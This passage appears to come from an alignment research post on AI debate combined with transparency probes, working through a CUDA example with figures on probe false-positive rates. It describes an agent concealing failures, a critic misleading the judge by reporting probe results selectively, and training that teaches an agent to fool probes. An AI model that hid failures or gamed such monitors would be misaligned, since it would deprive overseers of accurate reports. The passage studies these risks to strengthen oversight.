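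Hubinger's 11 proposals include debate with transparency tools. In the CUDA example, the critic could run a probe on the agent and show the judge a result that indicates a concealed failure. The critic has a reason to look in the right place, and the agent can challenge a misleading result. But the judge needs to know how reliable the probe is. If it flags 90% of hidden failures and 10% of honest runs, and 5% of runs contain a hidden failure, only 32% of its flags would be correct. A flag would then give the critic a good reason to check the CUDA folder but would not prove much by itself.

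A critic that can choose among probes can also mislead the judge by reporting results selectively. If it runs ten independent probes that each wrongly flag 10% of honest runs, at least one will flag an honest run 65% of the time, and the critic can show the judge only that result. The judge should therefore see every probe's results, or the developer should choose the probe before the debate begins.

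Using a probe in debates also rewards the agent for fooling it. A developer could keep some probes out of training and use them only to test the finished agent. If those probes detected deception, the developer would have to change the training without rewarding the agent for passing them.
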